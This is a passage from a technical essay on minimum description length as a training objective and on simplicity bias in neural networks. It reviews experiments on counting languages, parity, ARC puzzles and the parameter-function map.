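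The best network had trained on 950 strings, the longest with n = 21. It handled every string up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. One of its memory values counted imperfectly, ending slightly below zero. Its accuracy on strings up to n = 1,500 was 77.3%. That figure is hard to interpret because it covers all the symbols after the first b, and most of those are also b's. A network that always predicted b would score over 99% without ever recognizing the end of a string, so the first failure is more informative.

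The training loss barely distinguished the two networks. Both had a cross-entropy of 0.358 per symbol in natural-log units, or 0.52 bits. The best network trained without early stopping or regularization had a slightly lower loss than the golden network, 0.357, but its accuracy was only 65%. A string with n of 73 or more turns up about once in 200 billion draws, so correct counting at that length makes no measurable difference to the average loss. Only the objective's term for the model could therefore favour a counter that never leaks.

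Lan and colleagues computed the MDL score (model bits plus data bits) for each network and for a grid of nearby settings of its weights. The lowest score was about 3,920 bits around the golden network and 5,880 around the trained one. The two networks encode the data almost equally well, so nearly all of the 1,960-bit difference is in the weights. An LSTM of this size has 108 weights, so the difference is about 18 bits per weight.

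The usual penalties, L1 and L2, reverse the ranking of the golden and trained networks. L2 regularization works like weight decay, and L1 penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. A coefficient λ sets the strength of each. With L2 and λ = 0.1, the lowest total was about 37,200 around the golden network and 42 around the trained one.

Part of this ratio comes from the choice of 127. With weights of about 20, the network would lose only two billionths of the count per step, and the penalty would fall to about 1,000. But the forget gate reaches exactly 1 only for an infinite input, so a penalty on weight size always pulls a counter towards leaking. With an input of 5, the gate keeps 99.3% of the count at each step, and after 73 steps only 61% of the first a's contribution is left. Weight decay therefore works against exact counting here, although it favoured the rule in modular addition.

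### Finding the counter from scratch

A search may not find the golden network, even though it has a better MDL score. Gradient descent cannot follow the MDL score, because the length of a fraction jumps up and down as a weight changes. An earlier paper by Lan, Chemla, Katzir and Michal Geyer, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. These networks have no fixed layers, so the search could add or remove units and connections as well as change weights.

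For aⁿbⁿ, the search produced a small network with a single counter, and the paper proves that it is correct for every n. Other networks learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ and addition, often with perfect accuracy. Results were worse with only 100 training strings. The method also failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested round and square brackets, which requires a stack to remember which kind of bracket to close next. The search ended with a network whose MDL score was worse than that of a correct hand-built network, so the failure was in the search rather than the objective.

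### Starting from the right answer

Abudy avoided the problem of search by starting from a correct network and checking whether each objective preserved it. The thesis covers six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1 (one kind of bracket), Dyck-2, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a "Toy-English" with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". Each language has a golden network that matches the true probabilities, not just the most likely next symbol.

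In the first experiment, a genetic algorithm trained networks on 500 strings and could change both their weights and their architecture. Its population contained one golden network among random ones. The algorithm minimized the data bits, either alone or plus the network's description length, an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty. When it minimized the data bits alone, a cap of about three times the golden network's length kept the networks from growing without limit.

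The table gives the total description length of the golden network and of the MDL choice, then how far each chosen network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum. An asterisk means the network assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurred, so its loss was infinite until Abudy replaced the zeros with 10⁻¹⁰.

| Language | Golden, bits | MDL choice, bits | Test loss, MDL | L1 | L2 | None |
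|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 1,671 | 1,668 | 0.1% | 0.2%* | 11.4%* | 13.0%* |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 1,725 | 1,725 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2%* | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 1,657 | 1,657 | 0.1% | 7.5%* | 10.7%* | 15.1%* |
| Dyck-2 | 2,701 | 2,457 | 2.0% | 16.1%* | 21.3%* | 12.5%* |
| Nested sums | 3,548 | 3,012 | −0.4% | 1.0%* | 1.4%* | 7.0%* |
| Toy-English | 3,103 | 2,646 | 2.0%* | 12.6%* | 21.0%* | 39.4%* |

For every language, MDL gave the best test loss or one very close to the optimum. The other objectives mostly replaced the golden network with one that fitted the 500 strings better but new strings worse.

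For aⁿbⁿ, we can measure the gap directly by adding up the bits. The second experiment, also in the table, used the same genetic algorithm but let it change only the weights and biases.

| Genetic search on aⁿbⁿ | Network, bits | Data, bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden network | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 |
| MDL | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 |
| L1 | 460 | 1,498 | 1,958 |
| L2 | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 |
| None, with a cap | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 |
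| L1, weights only | 217 | 1,529 | 1,746 |
| L2, weights only | 268 | 1,529 | 1,797 |
| None, weights only, with a cap | 385 | 1,525 | 1,910 |

All of these networks compress the strings, since the uniform code would take at least 4,800 bits. When the architecture could change, the gap to the MDL solution was 446 bits under L2, 290 under L1 and 250 with no penalty. The network trained without a penalty encoded the data in 44 fewer bits than the golden network, but took 291 more bits to describe. It memorized in the sense that it fitted accidents of the sample. With the architecture fixed, the gap fell to 78 bits under L1 and 129 under L2. Most of the excess therefore came from extra units and connections, which a penalty on the size of weights hardly discourages.

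No choice of λ would have made L1 or L2 rank the golden network above the networks they selected for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, nested sums and Toy-English, because those networks had both fewer data bits and a smaller penalty. On the two bracket languages, the selected networks had larger penalties, so a larger λ would have ranked the golden network above them. A golden network with different weights might also have done better under L1 or L2.

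### Gradient descent from a golden network

None of those totals comes from gradient descent. Abudy tested gradient descent in a third experiment, on the three languages that had a golden network made only of smooth functions. Training started from the golden weights and ran for 1,000 passes, with no regularization or with L1 or L2 at λ = 1. MDL has no gradient, so Abudy left it out. Each cell gives the approximate bits for the weights, then the test loss above the optimum.

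| Language | Golden start | No regularization | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 274 / 0.1% | 5,524 / 0.2% | 5,854 / 0.5% | 5,610 / 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 599 / 0.0% | 20,043 / 0.1% | 20,541 / 0.9% | 19,909 / 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 148 / 0.8% | 4,876 / 1.0% | 5,138 / 5.0% | 4,874 / 4.4% |

Abudy concludes that training with any of the objectives moves the network away from the golden solution and makes it worse. The percentages do change in that direction, but the first two columns are nearly the same, and the small change on aⁿbⁿ can be explained without the network having become worse.

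The data bits of the golden network imply that the 500 training strings contained 500 decisions to stop adding a's and 1,289 to continue, so the frequency of stopping was 0.279 in this sample, not 0.3. A perfect counter that used the sample's frequency would encode the training strings in 2.6 fewer bits than the golden network and have a test loss 0.17% above the optimum. Gradient descent without regularization saved 2.9 bits, about 0.6 of them by correcting a slight imprecision in the starting weights, and its test loss was 0.2% above the optimum. The network that genetic search chose under MDL saved 2.4 bits, and its test loss was 0.1% above. The unregularized network therefore probably still counted, and training had only changed one probability to fit the sample, as it had under MDL. The test loss can't confirm that the network still counted, because long strings have almost no weight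 in it.

Under L1 and L2 the damage was larger than in genetic search, and of a different kind. On Dyck-1 the loss rose on the training strings too, by 17 to 19 bits, because the penalty pulled the weights away from values that fitted both the training strings and new ones. This is underfitting, and a smaller λ would presumably have reduced it.

The change looks much larger when measured in bits for the weights, which grew twentyfold for the aⁿbⁿ network. But the weights themselves barely moved. Without regularization, the sum of their absolute values went from 56.9 to 57.9. A weight of 15 takes 13 bits in the fraction code, but if it drifts to 14.937 it takes 51. Written out exactly in this code, a 32-bit weight close to 1 takes about 100 bits, three times its size in an ordinary file. Nearly all of the 5,250 extra bits must therefore come from writing slightly shifted numbers as fractions.

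### Is the objective to blame?

Lan and colleagues argue that networks fail to learn exact rules because of the objective, not because of bad luck in training, too little data or poor settings. Abudy agrees, and adds that gradient descent may sometimes do well with a flawed objective because it never fully minimizes that objective. They have a good case for cross-entropy, which cannot separate a perfect counter from one that fails at n = 73. In a finite sample, some wrong network will always have the lower loss. In 2023, El-Naggar and colleagues proved that for a simpler kind of recurrent network, the weights for exact counting do not lie at an optimum of the usual losses.

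Whether MDL is the cure is harder to judge from these experiments, since several features of them favour it.

The first is the grid around the golden LSTM, where Lan and colleagues found that the golden network had the lowest MDL score. They took this as a sign that a search with MDL would lead to the correct solution, at least from nearby. But the grid follows random directions, and a random step turns short fractions such as 127/1 into long ones. So almost any hand-built network whose weights are short fractions would score lowest on such a grid, even if it computed the wrong rule, unless it fitted the data very badly.

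Similarly, the golden networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 in Abudy's experiments came from earlier searches that minimized the same kind of MDL score, so it is unsurprising that MDL kept them. The other three golden networks did not come from such a search, and MDL replaced each of them with a shorter network.

The rounding matters most for the size of the gap. The fraction code suits simple weights picked by hand, but it encoded the trained LSTM's weights with denominators of up to 1,000 whether or not the network's predictions needed that precision. If the weights could be rounded to eighths without increasing the loss, a weight of 0.357 would become 3/8 and take 15 bits instead of 41. Saving 18 bits per weight would close the gap of 1,960 bits. That may not be possible, because an imperfect counter could depend on finely balanced weights. DeMoss and colleagues searched for the shortest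 file within a loss tolerance when they measured networks that grok. The figure of 5,880 bits involves no such search, so it is an upper bound and perhaps a loose one.

The L1 and L2 penalties in the LSTM comparison were also very strong. Even at λ = 0.1, the lowest total loss around the trained network was 42, and the network's own cross-entropy would account for 0.36 of that. With penalties this large, fitting the data does little to reduce the total loss. The best of the 3,360 runs used neither penalty.

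Lan and colleagues accept that no search of the weights can be exhaustive, and that L1 or L2 might have a better optimum that also counts perfectly, though they think this is unlikely. They also concede that gradient descent would probably never reach the extreme solutions that motivate the fraction code, in which a tiny weight stores a lot of information in its digits. They answer that such solutions still exist and that a better search could find them.

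The networks are also small. The LSTM has a memory of three numbers, and the golden network for aⁿbⁿ fits into 139 bits. Abudy defends small tasks because they can be understood completely, and suggests that a network that cannot learn a simple grammar is unlikely to capture the full structure of a natural language. Lan and colleagues see no reason in principle why their results should not carry over to transformers, but neither work tests this.

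### When the shortest description is not the true rule

Lan and colleagues also considered whether a wrong network might have a better MDL score than a correct one. They thought this unlikely with a reasonable code, but Abudy's results contain two examples.

On Dyck-2, the MDL choice takes 2,457 bits in total, 243 fewer than the golden network, but its test loss is 2% above the optimum. In the weights-only experiment, MDL shortened the golden network from 579 to 490 bits without changing its predictions, which reduced the total to 2,612 bits. That is the shortest exact solution in these experiments, but for 500 strings its total is still 154 bits longer than the inexact network's. The inexact network needs about 0.05 more bits for each new string, so at that rate the exact solution would have the shorter total after roughly 3,000 strings.

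The Toy-English case is more serious. MDL cut the total from 3,103 bits to 2,646 and again ended 2% above the optimum. This network also gives zero probability to a word that can occur, and therefore to some grammatical sentences. One such sentence in the training sample would have made its data term infinite and ruled it out, but evidently there were none. The MDL choice for nested sums is probably not exact either. Its test loss is 0.4% below the optimum, which is possible only because the test set leaves out long expressions, so a network can lower its loss by giving short ones too much probability.

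MDL should behave this way. It picks the explanation that gives the shortest total description of the data at hand, and with little data an approximation can give a shorter one than the true rule. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that MDL is not immune to overfitting. Abudy replies that a network that follows the general rule with some noise is better than one that has learned the wrong rule, and some of the MDL networks do implement counters and stacks while getting the probabilities slightly wrong. That seems fair for Dyck-2, where the loss was small and the network never excluded a correct symbol, but it is less convincing for Toy-English.

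The gap measures how many bits separate a trained network from the MDL solution, which may not be the true rule. On Dyck-2, a network could close this gap without learning the true rule. On aⁿbⁿ, the MDL solution and the true rule coincide because the rule is so short that the bits it saves in encoding 500 strings easily exceed the bits needed to describe it.

The fraction code is hard to use in practice because gradient descent cannot minimize it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some description-length objectives for transformers achieve near-optimal compression in the limit, but finds that they may be hard to optimize.

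## Description length as the training objective

The counting experiments had to use genetic search to minimize description length because the fraction code has no useful gradient. Other researchers have built description lengths that gradient descent can reduce. Their results help separate two reasons training may miss a short solution. One is a failure of the objective, where some bad network scores better than the good one, so a better optimizer would only make things worse. The other is a failure of search, where the good network scores better but training never reaches it.

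If we know a good solution, we can compute the objective for both it and the trained network to tell whether the objective or the search failed. The objective failed on aⁿbⁿ, where an imperfect counter had lower cross-entropy than the perfect one, and the search failed on Dyck-2, where the first genetic algorithm did not reach the hand-built network's score. A better score for the known solution does not prove that the objective is sound, though, because an untested bad network might score better still.

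### Noisy weights

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) introduced the variational code that Blier and Ollivier later applied to images, with disappointing codelengths. Training adjusted the mean and spread of each noisy weight, along with the default distribution, a mixture of five Gaussians. If the weights cluster around a few values, the mixture can put a narrow peak at each value, and a weight near a peak takes few bits to encode.

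Hinton and van Camp tested the method by using 128 properties of each peptide molecule to predict its effectiveness. The network had 521 weights and only 105 training molecules. Without a penalty, its squared error on new molecules was 0.967 times that of always guessing the average. Weight decay of a carefully chosen strength reduced this ratio to 0.317, and the description-length objective reduced it to 0.286.

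To get this result, they had to count only 5% of the bits for the weights at first and raise the share to 100% in steps. When they counted all the bits from the start, the network quickly made all its weights equal and predicted the average for every molecule. This useless network also had the lowest total description length of any they found. They call this "a serious embarrassment" for either the MDL principle or their code. The gradual schedule therefore helped by keeping training away from the best-scoring solution, so the fault lay in the objective.

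The small dataset may explain it. With squared errors, a model whose error ratio is r saves (n/2) log₂(1/r) bits on n cases. At a ratio of 0.286, that is 95 bits for 105 molecules, or less than a fifth of a bit per weight. The network probably fitted its training molecules better than that, but its weights still had to be described in very few bits. With 1,000 molecules, the same ratio would save about 900 bits, and the useful network might have had the shorter total description.

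### Programs that write weights

In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced gradient descent with a search for short programs that write out a network's weights. The search favours programs with low Levin complexity, which is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Including the running time avoids the problem that there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop.

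Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated two of the experiments. In one, a network with 100 inputs and no hidden layer must learn from three examples to count how many inputs are 1. The correct solution sets every weight to 1, but three examples give only three equations for 100 weights, so infinitely many other settings also fit the examples.

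The programs are lists of numbers that use 13 kinds of instruction. The search tries all programs of length one, then all of length two, and so on, giving the shorter programs more time in each round. At length four it found the program 1, 0, 2, 0. The first two numbers mean "output the contents of address 0", which are 1, and the last two mean "jump back to address 0". The program fills all 100 weights with 1s in 201 steps, and the network then counts correctly on every input.

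Here the search succeeds because the solution is only four numbers long. The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with length, and Schmidhuber's results were for toy problems.

### What the shortest network would achieve

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) prove that when a short program generates the labels, the network with the shortest description that fits the training data generalizes with high probability. They define a small programming language with loops, conditions, addition and comparison, and show how to convert any program in it into a feedforward network. The resulting weights are highly repetitive. Their encoding records a repeated run of bits once, along with the number of repetitions, so a short program becomes a network with a short description.

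The proof uses the same counting argument as the guarantees for compressed image classifiers. The shortest network that fits the training data takes at most s bits, where s is the length of the network converted from the true program. The number of networks this short grows only exponentially with s, while the chance that a network with an error above ε fits all n examples is less than e^(−εn). When n is well above s/ε, it is unlikely that any network this short with an error above ε fits all the examples. The argument does not depend on how networks are encoded as bits, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states it for predictors in general.

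For a program with L statements, V variables and no value above B, the shortest network that fits n training examples has an error at most proportional to L³V² ln B / n. Chatterjee and Sudijono's main example is checking whether a number is prime. Suppose we label n random numbers between 1 and N as prime or not prime. The shortest network that fits these labels has an error of order (ln N)/n on other numbers in that range. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" already has an error of about 1/ln N. The result is therefore informative only when n is much larger than (ln N)².

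For numbers up to one billion, (ln N)² is only about 430, but the formula also has a large constant factor. The pseudocode for checking primes has seven statements and seven variables before multiplication is written out as repeated addition, so L³V² is 16,807, and the products it computes can reach 10^18. If the remaining constant were 1, it would take about 14 million examples for the bound to fall below 5%, the error rate of always answering "not prime". That is still a small fraction of the full table, and the bound may be far from tight.

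The network in the theorem must fit every label, including wrong ones. If a fraction ρ of the labels is corrupted, the error is of order ρ plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) describes similar behaviour, called tempered overfitting, for the shortest program that fits noisy data. A two-part code can do better because its model doesn't have to fit the wrong labels, which the data term can record as exceptions.

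Two limits of the theorem matter for the experiments below. It applies to the shortest network but does not show that gradient descent, or any other practical method, would find that network. It also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it gives no guarantee for strings longer than those in training.

### A code for every regularity

The theorem depends on a code that suits its programming language. Other codes miss some regularities. The fraction code gives a weight of 127 a short description but cannot exploit a repeated pattern in a matrix, while low-rank approximation can exploit some such patterns but not others. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ask whether an objective for transformers could reward any regularity that a program can express. The ideal total is

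the minimum over functions f of [K(f) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, f)],

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. They call an objective asymptotically optimal if its lowest value comes within a constant of this ideal as the transformer gets more layers and a longer context. The constant does not depend on the data.

They prove that such objectives exist by making a transformer imitate a general-purpose computer. A fixed set of weights acts as the interpreter. The program is stored in extra vectors placed before the input, one bit per vector, and adding layers lets it run for more steps. A 500-bit program then adds 500 bits to the description, plus a constant for the interpreter. The constant becomes negligible for large datasets but could exceed the whole description of a small task.

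This first construction provides no gradient for training, so Shaw and colleagues also prove the result for a variational code whose default distribution is an adaptive mixture of normal curves, much like Hinton and van Camp's. The mixture matters because programs consist of discrete bits. If the default is a single normal curve centred on zero, storing one bit in a weight's sign with 99.9% reliability takes at least 1.7 bits, and greater reliability takes more. One bit is enough if the default has narrow peaks at −1 and +1. Vectors beyond the end of the program take no bits, because their distributions can stay equal to the default.

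More familiar methods come close to the ideal only when combined. If a transformer rounds its weights, uses the same weights in every layer and includes only as many program vectors as it needs, a k-bit program increases the bound on description length by k bits plus the logarithm of the maximum number of vectors. With separate weights in each layer, the bound grows with the number of layers, however simple the function is. If the program is stored in the feed-forward layers, the number of weights grows with the square of the program's length, and low-rank approximation does not help because the rank grows too.

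### Parity from two starting points

Shaw and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish a failure of the objective from a failure of search. The task was parity, which means computing whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained 42-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 digits.

The known solution came from a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The compiled network reads one digit per layer and flips a stored bit whenever the digit is 1. The table compares training from these weights with training from random ones. All three networks classified every training string correctly.

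| Starting weights | Objective | Weights, bits | Training labels, bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The constructed solution scores better by a factor of more than 3,000, so the search failed. The uniform code takes 100,000 bits for the training labels, and a network with every weight fixed at zero, which has learned nothing, would achieve about the same total. Training from random weights ended with a total 28 times as long. We know that a short variational code exists for parity, whereas Blier and Ollivier could not tell whether one existed for their image labels.

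The 870-bit figure excludes the description of the mixture itself, which is small compared with the gap of 2.8 million bits. It is also only an upper bound on the minimum, so a network with a shorter description might fit the training strings and fail on longer ones, although this seems unlikely with such a short rule and so many examples. The experiment does not test the asymptotic theorem, because the constructed network computes parity directly and does not use the program vectors.

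The choice of optimizer made a difference but did not solve the problem. The random-start result in the table comes from Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the weights took 2.4 million bits, but the labels took 158,000, more than they would with guessing.

Parity is hard for transformers, so Shaw and colleagues repeated the comparison on a trivial task, copying four binary digits through a small network with 16 hidden units. A solution set by hand uses only three values, 20, −10 and 0, for all 148 weights. Encoding these weights takes about 128 bits with one narrow peak per value, each sized to match how often its value occurs. Shaw and colleagues reported a lower total, 98.7 bits, probably because some weights don't affect the output and can stay at the default.

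When training started from random weights, the best total was 337 bits, even though the network copied every digit correctly. To reach it, the researchers had to multiply the bits for the weights by 0.01 in the loss. With a multiplier of 1, the weights kept fewer than 3 bits of information, and the network did little better than chance. This resembles the trap of 1993, but here a much better solution existed. The peaks of the learned default distribution had also merged into a single broad one, whereas the hand-set solution relies on several narrow peaks. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this is one cause of the failure. Once the peaks have merged, moving one weight towards a round value saves little, because the saving depends on many weights sharing that value.

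Other recent methods use rougher measures of description length. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains networks that learn a curve for each connection, and penalizes the expected number of active terms. The paper describes the penalty as a regularizer motivated by MDL, not a complete code. *Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation* (2026) uses a similar trade-off to allocate capacity across the layers of a language model, and proves optimality only for its simplified objective. Even fully minimizing such objectives would not guarantee the shortest description.

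### One puzzle at a time

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) also uses an incomplete code, but its method, CompressARC, shows that gradient descent on a description length can produce rules that generalize from very few examples. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 gives a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

They start with the shortest program that prints an entire puzzle, with any grid allowed in place of the missing answer. Listing the known grids would make the program long, so a short program would have to use the puzzle's rule. It would probably apply the rule to the missing answer too, because making an exception takes extra bits.

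In place of arbitrary programs, CompressARC uses a network that turns an array of numbers, z, into probabilities for the colour of every cell. Its basic objective is

KL(distribution of z ‖ default) + Σ −log₂ p(known grids | z, network).

The first term is the number of bits Alice needs to send z, and the second is the number she needs to correct the network's predictions for the known grids. As with requential coding, actually sending z this way would take exponential time, so Liao and Gu calculate the expected length without producing the message. For each puzzle:

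1. Start with random weights and a distribution of z that takes many bits to send.
2. Draw a z, compute the two terms, and use gradient descent to adjust both the weights and the distribution of z.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times, recording the grid that the network produces for the missing answer.
4. Submit the two answers that came up most often, giving less weight to early and uncertain ones.

The network has 76,000 weights and is trained on no other puzzles. It solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, lists the work as third among the paper awards. Language models had already scored much higher, including 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in 2024, but they had been trained on vast amounts of text.

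In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. The network's answer developed in stages:

| Training step | The network's answer |
|---|---|
| 50 | Light blue lines in the right places, other colours arbitrary |
| 150 | Neighbouring cells have similar colours |
| 200 | Patches of colour end at the lines, and the corners are black |
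| 350 | Side boxes have the right colours, but the centre is unclear |
| 1,500 | Correct, with occasional errors |

Liao and Gu could read part of the solution from z, which consists of 18 arrays of different shapes. After training, only four contained any information. These included the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would describe the puzzle.

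### The bits that CompressARC leaves out

The objective does not count the bits in the network's weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take 2.4 million bits, while the largest ARC grid, with 900 cells and ten colours, takes about 3,000 bits under the uniform code. Liao and Gu acknowledge that leaving out the weights is "somewhat reckless" and think including them might improve the results. They also count errors on the known grids more heavily than the bits for z, so the loss is not an exact codelength even for the parts it covers.

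Training can therefore lower the loss by moving information from z into the weights, where it doesn't count toward the loss. This seems to have happened in a puzzle that involves drawing a box around a shape. Between steps 600 and 1,000, the information in one large array of z fell sharply while the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu believe the network had memorized the array's contents in its weights.

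The architecture limits this kind of memorization. Swapping two colours or rotating the grids in z makes the same change to the output, whatever the weights. The weights alone therefore cannot specify that "up" goes with red and "down" with blue, so that information must be encoded in z, where it adds to the description length.

The same design makes it hard to tell how much of the score comes from minimizing description length. Liao and Gu tuned the architecture by hand, guided by the training puzzles, and built in operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. A standard image network trained only on the example pairs of each puzzle solved 0.75%, but it differed from CompressARC in both architecture and objective. A search through hand-written rules, with no network, reached 40% on a separate set of puzzles. CompressARC also fails on puzzles that require counting or repeating an operation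 many times, which its layers cannot easily express.

Some of its failures, however, come from search. In several runs on the puzzle with the coloured boxes, an array needed for the solution lost all its information early in training, and the network usually didn't find the right answer afterwards. Liao and Gu suggest that once an array contains only noise, the network stops learning to use it, and training then no longer pushes information back into it. They tried forcing each array to keep a minimum amount of information, but never saw an array recover after losing its information.

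## Whether training prefers simple functions

On parity, training from random weights produced a solution whose description was thousands of times longer than necessary. Yet networks large enough to memorize their training labels often learn a rule instead, even without regularization, so something other than the training objective must favour the rule. Many researchers call this simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to compute simple functions when more complex ones would fit the training data equally well. The bias could come from the architecture or from gradient descent, and experiments on very small networks can separate their effects.

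### Drawing networks at random

Each setting of a network's weights determines the function it computes, and many settings give the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this relation the parameter-function map and measure how evenly it spreads weight settings over functions. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits, one answer per combination, fully describes any function. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of the functions they describe.

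The experiment involved no training:

1. Draw all the weights at random.
2. Run the network on the 128 inputs and write down the string of answers.
3. Repeat this up to ten billion times and count how often each string appears.
4. Compare each string's frequency with its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the pieces needed to build the string by copying earlier parts of it.

Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fitted a law in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one makes up about 1% of all draws. Extended to every function, the law implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but only about the top ten of those orders can be observed with ten billion draws.

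All the frequent functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the curve. A function's frequency also correlated with the size of its smallest logical expression, so the result does not depend on one compressor.

### From frequency to description length

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a general bound on the probability of a function f:

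P(f) ≤ 2^(−aC(f) + b).

C(f) is the compressed length of f, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The idea behind the bound is the match between probabilities and codes. Bob can work out P if he knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights, and both have short descriptions. Alice can then send him any function in −log₂ P(f) bits. The shortest description of f is at most that long, plus a constant, so a function that random weights often produce must be simple. (This is essentially the volume code from the work on language models, in which each function's codelength depends on its share of weight space.)

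The bound rules out frequent complex functions, but it allows functions with short programs to be rare. It would also hold for a map that made all functions equally likely, so the theory does not imply the strong bias found in experiments.

The same approach gives a codelength for real labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that random weights would label 10,000 training images correctly, after merging the ten classes of each dataset into two. The uniform code uses 10,000 bits for these labels. We can calculate the codelengths under random weights from the guarantees on test error that the researchers report. For a convolutional network, the labels take about 2,050 bits on MNIST and 9,550 on CIFAR-10. For a fully connected network, the CIFAR-10 labels take about 10,500 bits, which is more than the uniform code. The bias in random weights therefore favours the correct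 labels strongly for handwritten digits but very little, if at all, for photographs. These figures depend on an approximation for very wide networks, so small differences mean little.

### Gradient descent compared with guessing

Random weights almost never fit a real training set, so simplicity bias can explain generalization only if it survives training. Suppose we drew networks at random, threw away every one that made a training error, and kept the rest. The probability that a kept network computes f would be

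P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where S is the training set and P(S) is the probability that random weights fit it. This is the Bayesian posterior. P(S) is the same for every f, so the preferences among functions that fit the data come entirely from the random weights. If gradient descent finds the same functions with the same frequencies, it adds no preference of its own.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network, each from different random weights, and stopped each run at the first pass without training errors. In the main experiment, a fully connected network learned from 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 possible functions. Drawing random weights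 until a network fit the training data would have taken far too long, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both gradient descent and the Bayesian estimate. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Bayesian estimate. The two methods also agreed fairly well for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews, and several variants of gradient descent.

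The agreement is less surprising than the number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that each test image had its own chance of being misclassified, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. If so, the probability of every function depends on only 100 error probabilities, one per image, and most of these are close to zero. The agreement then mainly shows that both methods tend to misclassify the same few images, which two accurate classifiers might do for other reasons. The comparison also covers only frequent functions, because the rest did not appear in a million runs.

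Wilson (2025) cites more direct evidence in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until the loss was low enough, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Geiping and colleagues found that large image networks did nearly as well when each training step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness of small batches. Wilson concludes that the optimizer's biases can help generalization but are not necessary for it. On this view, weights that fit the data and generalize take up far more volume than weights that fit but don't generalize, so even a random search for weights that fit would usually find ones that generalize.

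The choice of optimizer, batch size and learning rate still affects how often training finds particular functions, and it may matter more for large language models than for these networks. The Gaussian process describes a kind of infinitely wide network that doesn't learn new internal features, but feature learning probably explains much of what large models can do.

### Weakening the preference

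A correlation between simplicity and generalization doesn't show that one causes the other. One way to test this is to weaken the bias toward simple functions and see whether networks generalize worse. But with the usual type of unit, changing the spread of the starting weights barely changes the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, used tanh units instead, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. If the starting weights are large enough, a deep network of tanh units becomes chaotic, and tiny differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard and colleagues show that if such a chaotic network has infinitely many layers, every function is equally likely.

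They returned to functions of seven binary inputs. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any training set of this size. When the target function was simple, networks with large starting weights made many more errors than networks with small ones. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

The chaotic networks still had a strong simplicity bias. The researchers estimated that the simplest functions were 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But this bias was too weak to make a random network likely to be simple, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and all complexities are about equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together 2^10, or about 1,000,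 times as likely as those of complexity 20. The networks with small starting weights came close to exact cancellation.

Larger starting weights change the course of training as well as the initial bias, so worse generalization could have another cause. However, Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the trained networks without any training, from the formula

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m.

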